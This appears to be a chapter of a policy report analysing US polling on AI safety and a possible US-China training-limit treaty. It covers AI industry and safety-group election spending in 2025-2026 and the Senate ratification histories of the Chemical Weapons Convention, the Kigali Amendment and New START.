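Few people seem to mind slower development, but many are bothered by the prospect of losing to China. The comparison is rough because the pollsters asked at different times and described the cautious option differently. "Maintaining rules" may appeal to respondents more than "responsible development", whichever drawback the question mentions.

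Politico's September 2026 poll had similar results. According to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. Politico published these results in the same week that 76% of likely voters put safety ahead of innovation in the *Trump and AI* poll. The two results are compatible because only Politico's question made people consider the possible drawbacks of caution.

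Most people still favour caution when China is mentioned. Before the 2024 election, TIME reported a poll in which a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing ahead without regulation in order to compete with China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group associated with the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked people how fast AI should be developed, before and after raising the threat of China leading in AI. The share who wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. That survey dates from 2024 or earlier, when AI was much weaker and fewer people used it.

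Poll questions about falling behind China usually describe the United States slowing down alone. Politico's question is therefore more relevant to a domestic pause, like the one Sanders and Casar have proposed, than to a joint limit with China. Opponents cannot treat a split result on it as evidence that the public would reject a joint limit.

Many voters expect China to cheat, and for them slowing AI together is no different from slowing it alone. In the New Majority Project survey, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. The pollsters apparently did not ask whether inspections would change people's minds. If they would, verification matters to public opinion as well as to senators. General hostility toward China is less of an obstacle, since countries often negotiate arms control with rivals.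 In YouGov's November poll, *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), 28% of Americans called China an enemy and another 32% called it unfriendly.

Gallup found that 87% of Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within two decades. This fear could help either supporters or opponents of a binding agreement, because people might conclude that the country needs an agreement or that it needs stronger AI.

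Polls also leave some doubt about how much Americans care about being ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. Gallup had reported that 79% considered it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Pew's three positive answers total 77%, which is close to Gallup's figure, but a lobbyist could accurately quote either 43% or 77% from the Pew survey.

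Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call American leadership extremely or very important, by 54% to 34%. The gap between age groups was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so concern about the race with China is probably stronger among voters than among all adults.

Many Americans also seem to be wrong about which country leads in AI. In a Pew survey, 12% said the United States was more advanced, 36% said China was, 18% said the two were equal and 33% were not sure. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. Someone who knows that American companies are ahead might worry that a treaty with a fixed ceiling would let China catch up. Someone who thinks China is ahead might support the same ceiling because it would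 hold China back, or oppose it because it would leave the United States in second place. Polls can't distinguish these groups unless they ask which country respondents think is ahead.

### How wording and sponsors affect the results

In polling by the AI Policy Institute, support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative offered. The ban would last until research proved the systems safe. Respondents preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

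In a sample of 1,007, 63% chose a ban over no regulation, and 21% chose a ban over standards. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% chose the ban in the first but not in the second. Those answers are consistent for someone who prefers standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. Advocates and opponents of a ban could each cite one of these results as evidence that the public agrees with them.

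Polls on a treaty could show the same pattern. Respondents might prefer a treaty to no limits on AI by a wide margin, but choose it less often than American safety standards that don't require an agreement with China. The second comparison may be closer to the choice lawmakers face, since Congress could pass domestic rules first.

People also tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, especially on subjects they have not thought about. The AI Policy Institute got its highest figures from its three agree-or-disagree questions, including 82% agreement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. When the institute asked people whether they supported or opposed individual proposals for federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 71%. The format may not explain the whole difference, because the ideas in the agree-or-disagree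 statements may also have been more popular.

Pollsters can estimate this bias by reading half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose that a share *a* of people agree with any statement, and that a share *s* of everyone else really holds the view. If nobody is unsure, the share agreeing with the original statement is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, and the share agreeing with its opposite is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*), so the two add up to 1 + *a*. If 82% agreed with the statement about smarter-than-human AI and as many as 50% agreed with its opposite, *a* would be 32% and *s* would be about 74%. Agreement bias can therefore exaggerate a majority that would still be large without it. The bias would matter more for a proposal with 55% support, because it could make a minority view look like a majority one.

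A sponsor can influence a poll's results by choosing the questions, the background information and which findings to publicise. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. That is a fair description of what some researchers believe, but it also makes delay sound riskier. The firm also described the arguments for developing such systems, and 59% of respondents considered competition with other countries a good reason to do so. The Future of Life Institute instead highlighted the 64% who wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could show it was safe.

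Poll results are more convincing when the sponsor had little reason to want them. Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological leadership, and still found that 80% of respondents would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The New Majority Project's finding on distrust of China is closer to what a conservative group might hope to show, so it would be useful for a neutral pollster to repeat the question.

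How pollsters find respondents can also affect poll results. Pew, Gallup and RAND recruit most of their panel members by random sampling. The Maryland program and the AI Policy Institute used online panels that people volunteer to join, then weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting corrects for traits such as age or education but may miss others, such as comfort with technology, and the stated margins of error do not account for any bias that remains.

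People judge their own knowledge of AI poorly, which makes it hard to measure. In June 2026, 68% of adults told Gallup that they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. But when Bryson Gillette tested people in 2025, just under half knew that AI could already deceive humans. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were more open to unrestricted development than those who scored well on the test. Few people in either group are likely to have a settled opinion on whether a treaty should ban training above 10²⁴ operations, so their answers would depend mostly on how the pollster explained the question.

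### Why broad support may not change votes

A person can favour a treaty without considering it when voting. Political scientists call an issue's importance to a voter its salience. Pollsters can measure it by asking people to name the country's biggest problem without giving them a list, or by asking which issues would change their vote. Most of the questions above concern AI alone, so respondents did not have to rank it against prices or health care.

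The available evidence suggests that AI is still a low priority for many voters. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't mean they care a great deal about it themselves. In the October AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so voters who did care would have had no obvious party to support. Election results are better evidence than polls of which issues voters will act on.

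A senator has to consider how many voters would change their vote over an agreement, as well as how many support it. Suppose 70% of a state's voters favour an agreement and 20% oppose it, but only 2% of supporters would choose a senator on that issue alone, compared with 10% of opponents. Supporting the agreement would win the senator 1.4% of the electorate and lose 2%, a net loss of 24,000 votes in a state with 4 million voters. The senator could reasonably ignore a poll showing 70% support unless it also measured how strongly people felt.

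Low salience also makes support less stable. Advertising can more easily sway people who have barely thought about an issue, and opponents would probably run ads about Chinese inspectors during a ratification fight. The Maryland survey suggests that support for a weapons treaty could withstand some of this advertising, but its respondents heard both sides equally, whereas voters often hear more from one side.

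### A poll that could settle the question

A more useful poll would ask about a specific agreement. For example, the United States and China would both ban training above a stated amount of computing power, and inspectors from each country would visit data centers in the other. Pollsters would randomly give each respondent one of four versions of the question:

1. The agreement is with "other countries", and the question mentions no costs.
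2. The agreement is with China, and the question mentions no costs.
3. The agreement is with China, and the question states that Chinese inspectors would enter American data centers, that some benefits of AI would arrive later, and that China might cheat.
4. The question is the same as in version 3, but respondents first read the best arguments from each side.

Respondents would be assigned versions at random, so comparing support between versions 1 and 2 would measure the effect of naming China, between 2 and 3 the effect of the costs, and between 3 and 4 the effect of hearing a debate. Everyone would choose between the agreement, American safety rules without an agreement, and no new limits, so that a treaty could not win a majority just because the survey left out its main alternative.

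To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference when support is around 60%, each version of the question would need about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05², or roughly 1,500 people. Four versions would need 6,000, about six times as many as the AI Policy Institute surveyed. A sample of 1,000 split four ways could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Reliable comparisons among Republicans alone would need even more people.

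The pollsters should also ask whether the agreement would affect respondents' vote for senator, and interview them again two weeks later. If many people change their answers, their first answers were probably guesses. Safety groups and opponents of a treaty should agree on the wording beforehand, with neither paying for the whole survey, so that the losing side cannot easily blame the questions.

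If most respondents, including about half of Republicans, still chose the agreement in version 4, opponents could no longer argue that voters would reject it once they understood its drawbacks. If support fell from 65% in version 1 to 35% in version 3, safety groups would have to stop treating general worry about AI as support for a treaty. They could then test whether stronger inspections would restore support.

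The results would be most useful to senators if the pollsters also estimated support in each state by combining the answers with census data on who lives there. The 34 senators needed to block a treaty could come from as few as 17 states, so even a large national majority in favor might not be enough to get one approved.

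## Lobbying and election spending as a test of strength

Legislators pay more attention to public opinion when someone spends money to remind voters of an issue. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, investors and safety groups spent heavily on lobbying and elections, mostly over whether Congress should override state AI laws. The industry groups lost most of the contests that were in doubt. But their opponents won mainly by blocking a proposal in Congress and by helping Democrats in a very good year for Democrats. Those wins are weak evidence that they could persuade two thirds of the Senate to vote for a treaty.

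### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pushed for the ban, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions must concern federal money. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants.

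The safety groups that fought the ban had much more powerful allies. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing it because it would have taken power from their states. Anthropic also opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions, but she abandoned the deal a day later, after child safety advocates and conservatives such as Steve Bannon objected that the exceptions were too weak.

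Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins were already against it. Once the ban was clearly lost, Cruz and almost all its other supporters also voted to remove it, so the 99 to 1 margin is poor evidence of how many senators want strong AI rules.

The industry later got part of what it wanted from the president. Congress left a similar ban out of a defense bill that December, but Trump then used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

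In a fight over a treaty, the safety groups would need Congress to act, and the industry would have the easier job of blocking action, which the safety groups had in 2025. Governors would also have less reason to help, because the law implementing a treaty might override some of their own AI laws.

### Who pays for the networks

In August 2025, the industry's main donors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. They wanted Congress to replace state rules with one national law, as Stan reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, mostly attacks industry-backed candidates.

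*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces many of the donations and transfers through federal filings. The table adds figures from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) and *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (International Business Times, 2026).

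| Network | Main known donors | Money raised | Spending on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Over $140 million by April, by its own count | $28.4 million by mid-October |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Total unknown; the nonprofit passed $24.3 million to super PACs | About $15 million on one New York primary alone |
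| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and a professors' union | $11.7 million by mid-October, including its nonprofit | At least $1.2 million by mid-October |

Executives' gifts are easy to confuse with company money. The Brockmans gave their own money to Leading the Future, and the network's Palantir connection is Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who is one of its backers. But the press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (Tech Oversight Project, 2026) treats the network as a project of the three companies in its title. Hashim and Irwin reported that many OpenAI employees objected to Greg Brockman's support for the network, and that he withdrew a further $25 million donation.

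Anthropic, by contrast, gave as a company. It barred Public First's nonprofit from spending the money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The gift could still increase election spending indirectly. If it pays for the nonprofit's public education work, the nonprofit can pass more of its other donations to super PACs without naming those donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's total giving at over $180 million, but that figure includes companies and individuals on both sides of the dispute.

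Leading the Future's finances are hard to follow. The $28.4 million it had spent on races and the roughly $20 million it had left make up only about a third of the $140 million it said it had raised. Some of the rest may have been pledges or may have gone to its own nonprofit, Build American AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Sledge also found the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

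By November 6, the groups favouring stronger rules had outspent the industry's super PACs by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's count. Mancur Olson's theory of lobbying would predict the opposite, since the companies have more at stake than any ordinary citizen. But Olson made an exception for causes with a few rich donors, and this result fits it. Much of the money for stronger rules depends on employees of AI companies, who might not all support a treaty that stopped their employers from training new models.

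### The New York primary

The two large networks spent more than 40% of their primary money on one race. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The act requires large AI developers in the state to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge counted slightly less, $21.3 million in total, or 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries.

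The industry's donors spent $8 million against Bores, who finished second to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future had helped to defeat a legislator who wrote an AI law, which might worry other legislators. But Lasher also supports regulation. He campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The race is little evidence of Public First's strength either, because Bores lost with nearly twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him. Nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had stayed out. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which may be true, but he has an obvious reason to think so after losing.

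Research on campaigns gives some reason to expect spending to influence voters more in primaries than in general elections. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated in a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels.

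The networks may also have been trying to influence other politicians more than Manhattan voters. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, pointed out that one junior representative would have little effect on AI law. She thought a major aim was to send a message to other candidates considering a position on regulation.

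How well such a message works depends on how many races the network can afford. Suppose a representative thinks that voting for a strict AI bill would create a 10% chance of a campaign like the one against Bores, and that such a campaign would reduce their chance of re-election by 15 percentage points. On average, the threat would lower their chance of re-election by 1.5 points, so they would still support the bill if its popularity raised that chance by two points. With $20 million left, Leading the Future could pay for only two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. It would need much more money to frighten a few hundred legislators at once.

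The cryptocurrency industry had more success with this strategy, at least at first. Its super PACs spent about $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. The next year, 18 Senate Democrats voted for a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Fear of the super PACs was probably one of several reasons. But Brown won a Senate seat in 2026 despite more than $64 million in crypto spending against him, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of that $250 million came from crypto, so AI groups spent far less than the title suggests.

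### The general election

After the New York race, AI groups mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it on candidates who were almost certain to win. Such spending may earn a future legislator's goodwill, and it improves a network's record of victories, but it cannot change who sits in Congress.

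The network's largest expenditure on a close race was $4.8 million in South Carolina to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future's candidates also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina, Gage reported.

Leading the Future's donors began to lose interest in 2026. The network raised $25 million in the first quarter but nothing between July and September. A spokesman for Ron Conway, an investor and early donor, said Conway regretted giving. In October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim and Irwin thought the network had alienated Democratic donors by making partisan moves. By late October, groups that favour rapid AI development had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates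 attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

Public First did better, but only with Democrats. The table shows the results for the candidates whom Gage names.

| Candidates | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats supported by Public First | 4 | 0 |
| Republicans supported by Public First | 1 | 4 |
| Republicans supported by Leading the Future in close races | 0 | 3 |

Republicans backed by Public First, a safety group, did about as badly as those backed by Leading the Future, which suggests that a safety group's support was not decisive. In one Florida district where the networks supported opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. Party affiliation seems to have mattered more than AI policy in these races. This is a serious weakness for a treaty, because its supporters would need Republican votes and Public First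 mostly failed to elect sympathetic Republicans.

Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage's total is 11 because it counts Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The other was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat is harder to attribute to the national swing.

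Opponents of data centers had the clearest victories. Voters sided with them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, and almost half of the measures were in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Activists presumably put these measures on the ballot where they expected to win, so the results exaggerate national opposition. But Gallup had found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own area, so the opposition was not confined to a few towns.

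These voters were deciding about local construction, which they associate with higher electricity bills, water use and pollution. Someone who votes against a data center nearby may not mind if a company builds it in another state, whereas a limit on training would apply everywhere. The Senate also passed BAAJA, the permitting bill that the construction unions wanted, despite these results.

### Whether AI decided votes

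Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). WilmerHale thought many factors had driven the results but called AI "a newly prominent issue", because candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The two views are compatible, since candidates can talk about an issue often without changing many votes.

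Other accounts attributed more of the result to AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought anger over data centers had contributed to Democratic victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributed them to anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were crucial to their vote or a major influence on it. But voters can call several issues major, and many of those who named AI would have voted for the same party anyway.

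Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were "boosters" of AI, based on Newsweek's ratings of every member of Congress on AI policy. To tell whether AI affected these results, we also need to know how many of the Republicans who won were boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the election. A better test would compare boosters and sceptics of the same party in districts where Trump did equally well in 2024.

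The election could change AI policy even if AI was not the deciding issue. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argues that Democrats have made AI a priority, will need only a few Republican votes to end debate, and have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. Trump would still have to sign the bill. The Senate vote would help in judging a treaty's prospects, because senators would have to vote for a limit on American companies rather than decline to block one.

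### Lobbying in Washington

Election spending is easier to see than lobbying, but lobbyists would have more influence over the details of an agreement. Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports. The full totals for 2026 will not be public until late January 2027, when the last reports are due. In 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic spent less on lobbying that year than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

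Meta's much larger total does not mean it lobbied more on AI, because the company also lobbies Congress on privacy, competition and children's safety. A lobbying report lists the bills and subjects a company discussed but does not divide its spending among them, so even complete totals for 2026 could not show how much anyone spent on an agreement with China. The reports also leave out most advertising aimed at the public, such as a campaign urging voters to call their senators about a treaty.

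### Campaign messages about China

The networks' stated aims all concern domestic law, and none appears to have campaigned for or against an international agreement. But their ads are a poor guide to what they want. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A network could also ask candidates about a treaty in a private questionnaire, so the lack of public statements does not prove that it has no position.

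Some of the messages mentioned China. Texas candidate Chris Gober supported technology investment to "defeat China" in an ad that the Texas Tribune (2026) examined. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on the ad before the primary, which Gober won. The ad framed AI as a contest but did not mention agreements.

Build American AI paid social media influencers to promote American AI and to warn that Chinese AI could threaten jobs, privacy and national security, according to a WIRED investigation relayed by International Business Times UK in *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Some of the influencers had left-leaning audiences. If a treaty reached the Senate, the group could easily adapt this message to warn that China would cheat.

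A separate set of paid messages defended selling chips to China. In November an AI watchdog published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (Model Republic), which used tracking links to identify more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles. Many of the articles were friendly to the AI industry, and several supported Nvidia's sales to China. One post in the wider set disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, but the links do not establish who paid for the posts about chips.

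Messages that call Chinese AI a threat and messages that defend the sale of chips that would improve it both support letting American companies sell as much as they can with few restrictions. A joint limit on training would conflict with that aim, so the messages are some evidence that whoever paid for them would oppose one. They are weaker evidence of opposition to an agreement to report accidents, which would not restrict sales.

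At least one candidate who wanted a strict limit won a close race. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. He beat Mike Rogers, whom the pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future had supported with just over $1 million, White reported. His victory shows that a candidate can take this position and still win in a competitive state, but not that the position helped, since Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Texas that year.

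Opponents of a treaty would need to influence far fewer people than supporters would. If 31 senators were certain to vote no, opponents would need only three more to block it. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would give it more than $6 million to spend on each of the three, more than it spent in South Carolina. But only about a third of senators face voters at any one election, and most of those who won in November 2026 will not face them again until 2032. Graham's defeat also gives senators a reason to doubt that the network's money could help them keep their seats, or that taking it would be wise.

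## How interest groups decided earlier treaties

Several frontier developers have asked the government to regulate them, but support from a regulated industry has not always been enough to get a treaty passed. Chemical companies helped pass two agreements that restricted them, in 1997 and 2022. The Law of the Sea Convention failed in 2012 even though the oil industry, the largest business groups and the Navy all supported it. The New START nuclear treaty passed in 2010 without support from a regulated industry.

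In most of these fights, supporters won votes with side payments, meaning benefits the treaty did not require, such as new spending or an exemption for a local business.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making and storing chemical weapons. Because ordinary factories use some of the same ingredients, it became the first arms control treaty to allow routine inspections of private plants. The United States signed it in January 1993.

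The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had 192 mostly large members, helped develop the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for it. Its members had little to lose, since chemical weapons were not part of their business. According to the Congressional Record (1997), a Massachusetts senator who supported the convention told the Senate that it would affect about 2,000 American facilities. About 1,800 would fill in short forms, and the other 200 would probably be inspected. Staying out would have hurt the companies more, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The senator estimated the likely loss from staying out at $600 million a year, or 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports.

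Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Four former defense secretaries, including Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, sided with him, arguing that inspectors could not verify compliance and that the most dangerous governments would not join. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the treaty a burden on business and linked manufacturers' support for it to the prospect of selling more chemicals to countries like Iran.

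Senator James Inhofe argued that large companies might welcome strict requirements because small ones would find them harder to meet, an argument much like today's charge of regulatory capture. He said the treaty would affect between 3,000 and 8,000 companies. That was much higher than the supporters' count of facilities, so the two sides also disagreed about whom the treaty covered.

Supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention postponed a Senate vote in September 1996 because they were unsure of winning. President Bill Clinton made the treaty a priority early in 1997, and his staff negotiated with senators over a list of 33 conditions. The two sides agreed on 28, and the Senate struck the other five, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, so the conditions mostly governed how the president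 would carry it out. For example, inspectors would need a search warrant if a company refused them entry, and they could not send samples to foreign laboratories. Another condition capped the American contribution to the inspection agency at $25 million a year, with some exceptions.

Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential nominee, had objected to the treaty, but he endorsed it with these conditions the day before the vote. The Senate approved it 74 to 26 on April 24, 1997, with 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour.

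The implementing law took another 18 months. The Senate passed a version unanimously in May 1997, but the House combined it with sanctions on foreign companies that helped Iran build missiles. The combined bill passed 90 to 4 in the Senate and 392 to 22 in the House, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Clinton vetoed it in June 1998 because of the sanctions. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology while the bill was stalled, pointed out that chemical companies had accepted the treaty's reporting duties but still had no official guidelines for meeting them.

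Congress put the chemical weapons provisions into a spending law that October. The law let the president refuse an inspection, kept the ban on sending samples abroad, and exempted some chemicals from reporting, partly to help paper manufacturers. Acronym Institute's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998) recorded concern that other countries would copy the American exemptions. The chemical industry's support had helped get the treaty through the Senate, but it did not stop Congress from weakening the inspections afterwards.

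### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to amend the Montreal Protocol on ozone to phase down HFCs. Honeywell, Chemours and other American companies made substitutes for HFCs, so the limits would create demand for their newer products. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions from 2033.

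Manufacturers spent the first two years of Trump's first term unsuccessfully lobbying the White House to support the amendment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*. More than a dozen Republican senators asked Trump in 2018 to send it to the Senate. He never did, and that was enough to stop the treaty despite this support.

The manufacturers turned to domestic law instead. Environmental groups attracted Democrats and business groups attracted Republicans to a bill that would cut HFC production and use by 85% over 15 years. John Barrasso, the Wyoming Republican who chaired the Senate environment committee, wanted to limit separate state rules and protect uses that had no substitute. He reached a deal with the bill's sponsors in September 2020.

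Scientific American's *Congress Passes Major Climate Legislation in Year-End Omnibus* (2020) reported that the deal blocked new state rules on certain uses of HFCs for at least five years. The deal also let makers of bear spray and defense products in Wyoming keep using the gases. A summary by the refrigeration industry's trade association, AHRI (2020), described the changes as generally minor and mainly meant for smaller users. Congress added the bill to a 5,593-page spending package, which Trump signed that December.

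President Joe Biden sent the Kigali Amendment to the Senate in 2021. By then US law already required American companies to meet nearly identical limits on the same schedule, so rejecting the treaty would not have spared them any costs and could have lost them export markets. Shelley Moore Capito, the senior Republican on the environment committee, cited that law as her reason for supporting ratification, according to the Congressional Record (2022).

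Business was also unusually united behind the amendment, and a coalition letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) used the word "united". The Chamber warned senators that it might include the vote in its annual scorecard, while Americans for Prosperity's *Key Vote Alert* (2022) warned that a vote for the amendment might count against them.

About 20 conservative groups opposed the Kigali Amendment in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Leads Coalition Letter on Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*. They wrote that the prices of some HFCs had already quadrupled, and that only the refrigeration industry gained, at its customers' expense. They also thought that senators who had supported the domestic law should still reject the treaty, because an international commitment would make it much harder for Congress to relax the law if it proved too expensive. This is a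 serious objection to any binding agreement, because the difficulty of backing out is also what makes the agreement valuable to the other countries.

The groups' other complaint was that the Montreal Protocol treated China as a developing country, which gave it an extra decade to phase down production. Two Republican senators, Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan, proposed a declaration that China was not a developing country and a condition that the State Department seek to change its status. The Senate adopted both by 96 votes to 0. It then approved the treaty by 69 to 27. Of the 48 Republicans who voted, 21 supported it.

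Passing the domestic law first made ratification easier for senators like Capito to support, but a deal over domestic rules did not guarantee a vote for the treaty. Barrasso, who had negotiated the law, voted against the treaty, as did Lee and Sullivan, who had just amended it.

### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and restored the inspections that had lapsed in December 2009. It restricted the government's own weapons, so no private industry played the role that chemical companies had in 1997. Military leaders, arms control groups and the last six Republican secretaries of state supported it. The Heritage Foundation's new lobbying arm campaigned against it, as did the Senate's two most senior Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Jon Kyl.

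Kyl said his vote on New START would depend on the budget for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons. In August 2010 he denied setting a price, but he wanted a commitment that could cost up to $10 billion more than the administration had pledged, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). The administration's ten-year plan for the weapons complex grew from $80 billion in May to over $85 billion in November. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* notes that the administration had also committed well over $100 billion to modernising missiles and bombers.

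Kyl did not change sides. Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections, and two weeks later Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new members arrived. One Senate aide said that "the price for New START just went up", according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. President Barack Obama decided to look for at least nine other Republican votes.

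The spending plan helped Obama find some of the votes he needed for the New START treaty. In December 2010, four senior members of the Senate committee that controls spending, two from each party, wrote to him that they would vote for both the treaty and the money. They asked him to keep requesting the funds in future budgets, and he promised to do so for as long as he was president. One of the four, Lamar Alexander, then told the Senate that he would vote yes partly because of the "$85 billion 10-year plan" (Congressional Record, *New START Treaty*, 2010). Five more Republicans quickly followed him.

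The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on December 22, with 13 Republicans in favour. Money meant largely for Kyl had probably won over some of his colleagues, although Alexander also mentioned the inspections and the advice of military leaders. John McCain and two other senators won an amendment seeking assurances on missile defense, but McCain still voted against the treaty. A concession seems to work best on an undecided senator who can use it to justify a yes vote.

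Promises of future spending are also hard to keep. In February 2012, after Congress had capped federal spending, the administration proposed delaying one of the two main new buildings in the plan by at least five years. A senator who remembers that delay might insist that Congress provide the money before the vote on a treaty.

### The Law of the Sea Convention

The Law of the Sea Convention sets rules for shipping, fishing, undersea cables and the seabed. President Ronald Reagan rejected the original 1982 text because of its terms on seabed mining, and governments revised those terms in 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention in 2004 and again in 2007, but Senate leaders did not bring it to the floor either time.

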